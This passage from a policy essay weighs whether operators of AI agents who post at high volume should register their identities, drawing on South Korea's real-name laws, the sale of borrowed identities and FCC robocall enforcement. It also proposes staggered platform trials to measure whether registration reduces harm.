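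A threshold based on volume avoids some of this. McIntyre's leaflets expressed one person's opinion, and a person can do the same online without thousands of agents. Asking anyone who publishes more than, say, 1,000 posts a day to put their name in escrow would affect almost no individual critics. A few people with good reasons for secrecy would be affected, such as exiles who use agents to spread censored news, and they would need a registry outside the reach of the government they fear. South Korea's experience since 2012 partly supports a narrower rule. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that in 2022 the same court upheld, by five votes to four, identity checks on message boards run by public institutions.

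No form of escrow stops people from using borrowed names. South Korea also requires real names for mobile phones. In 2018 strangers in an online group offered a man 20,000 won, about $18, for each prepaid phone opened in his name, and he sent them copies of his identity card and bankbook (Asia Economy). Prosecutors charged the man. At that price, 5,000 identities would cost about $90,000, which the hypothetical operator could barely afford.

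### What would settle the question

Ticket brokers and robocallers, such as those who placed five billion warranty calls, break the rules on purpose. Many operators of AI agents are careless instead, like the person who left MJ Rathbun running, and may well obey a rule if ignoring it means losing access to a platform. Whether registration is worthwhile therefore depends on how much of the harm comes from operators who would comply.

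Suppose registration halves the harm that compliant operators do, because they know victims can find them, and does not change the harm that other operators do. If compliant operators cause 80% of all harm, total harm falls by 40%. If they cause 10%, as may be true of robocalls, it falls by 5%, and the loss of privacy would be very hard to defend. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer for agents. Platforms could find out by investigating a random sample of harmful acts and recording whether each operator had been careless or had tried to hide.

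A direct test would be to introduce registration on some platforms several months before others and compare the two groups. Researchers would need to measure harm by sampling what agents do, because complaints and enforcement cases can rise or fall even when the amount of harm stays the same. They would also have to follow users to platforms outside the trial, since South Korea's law might have looked more successful if only the websites it covered were counted. They would need to measure the drawbacks of registration too, including how many honest people stop posting, how many names leak, and how often officials obtain a name without a judge's order.

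The FCC could answer part of the question sooner by using American phone records to trace what happened to the traffic of the companies it removed in August 2025. If most of the illegal calls reappeared within months through companies with the same owners, a registry of AI operators would need strict ownership checks to do much good. If most of those calls stopped permanently, the case for giving regulators a similar power over agents would be much stronger than the yearly totals suggest.
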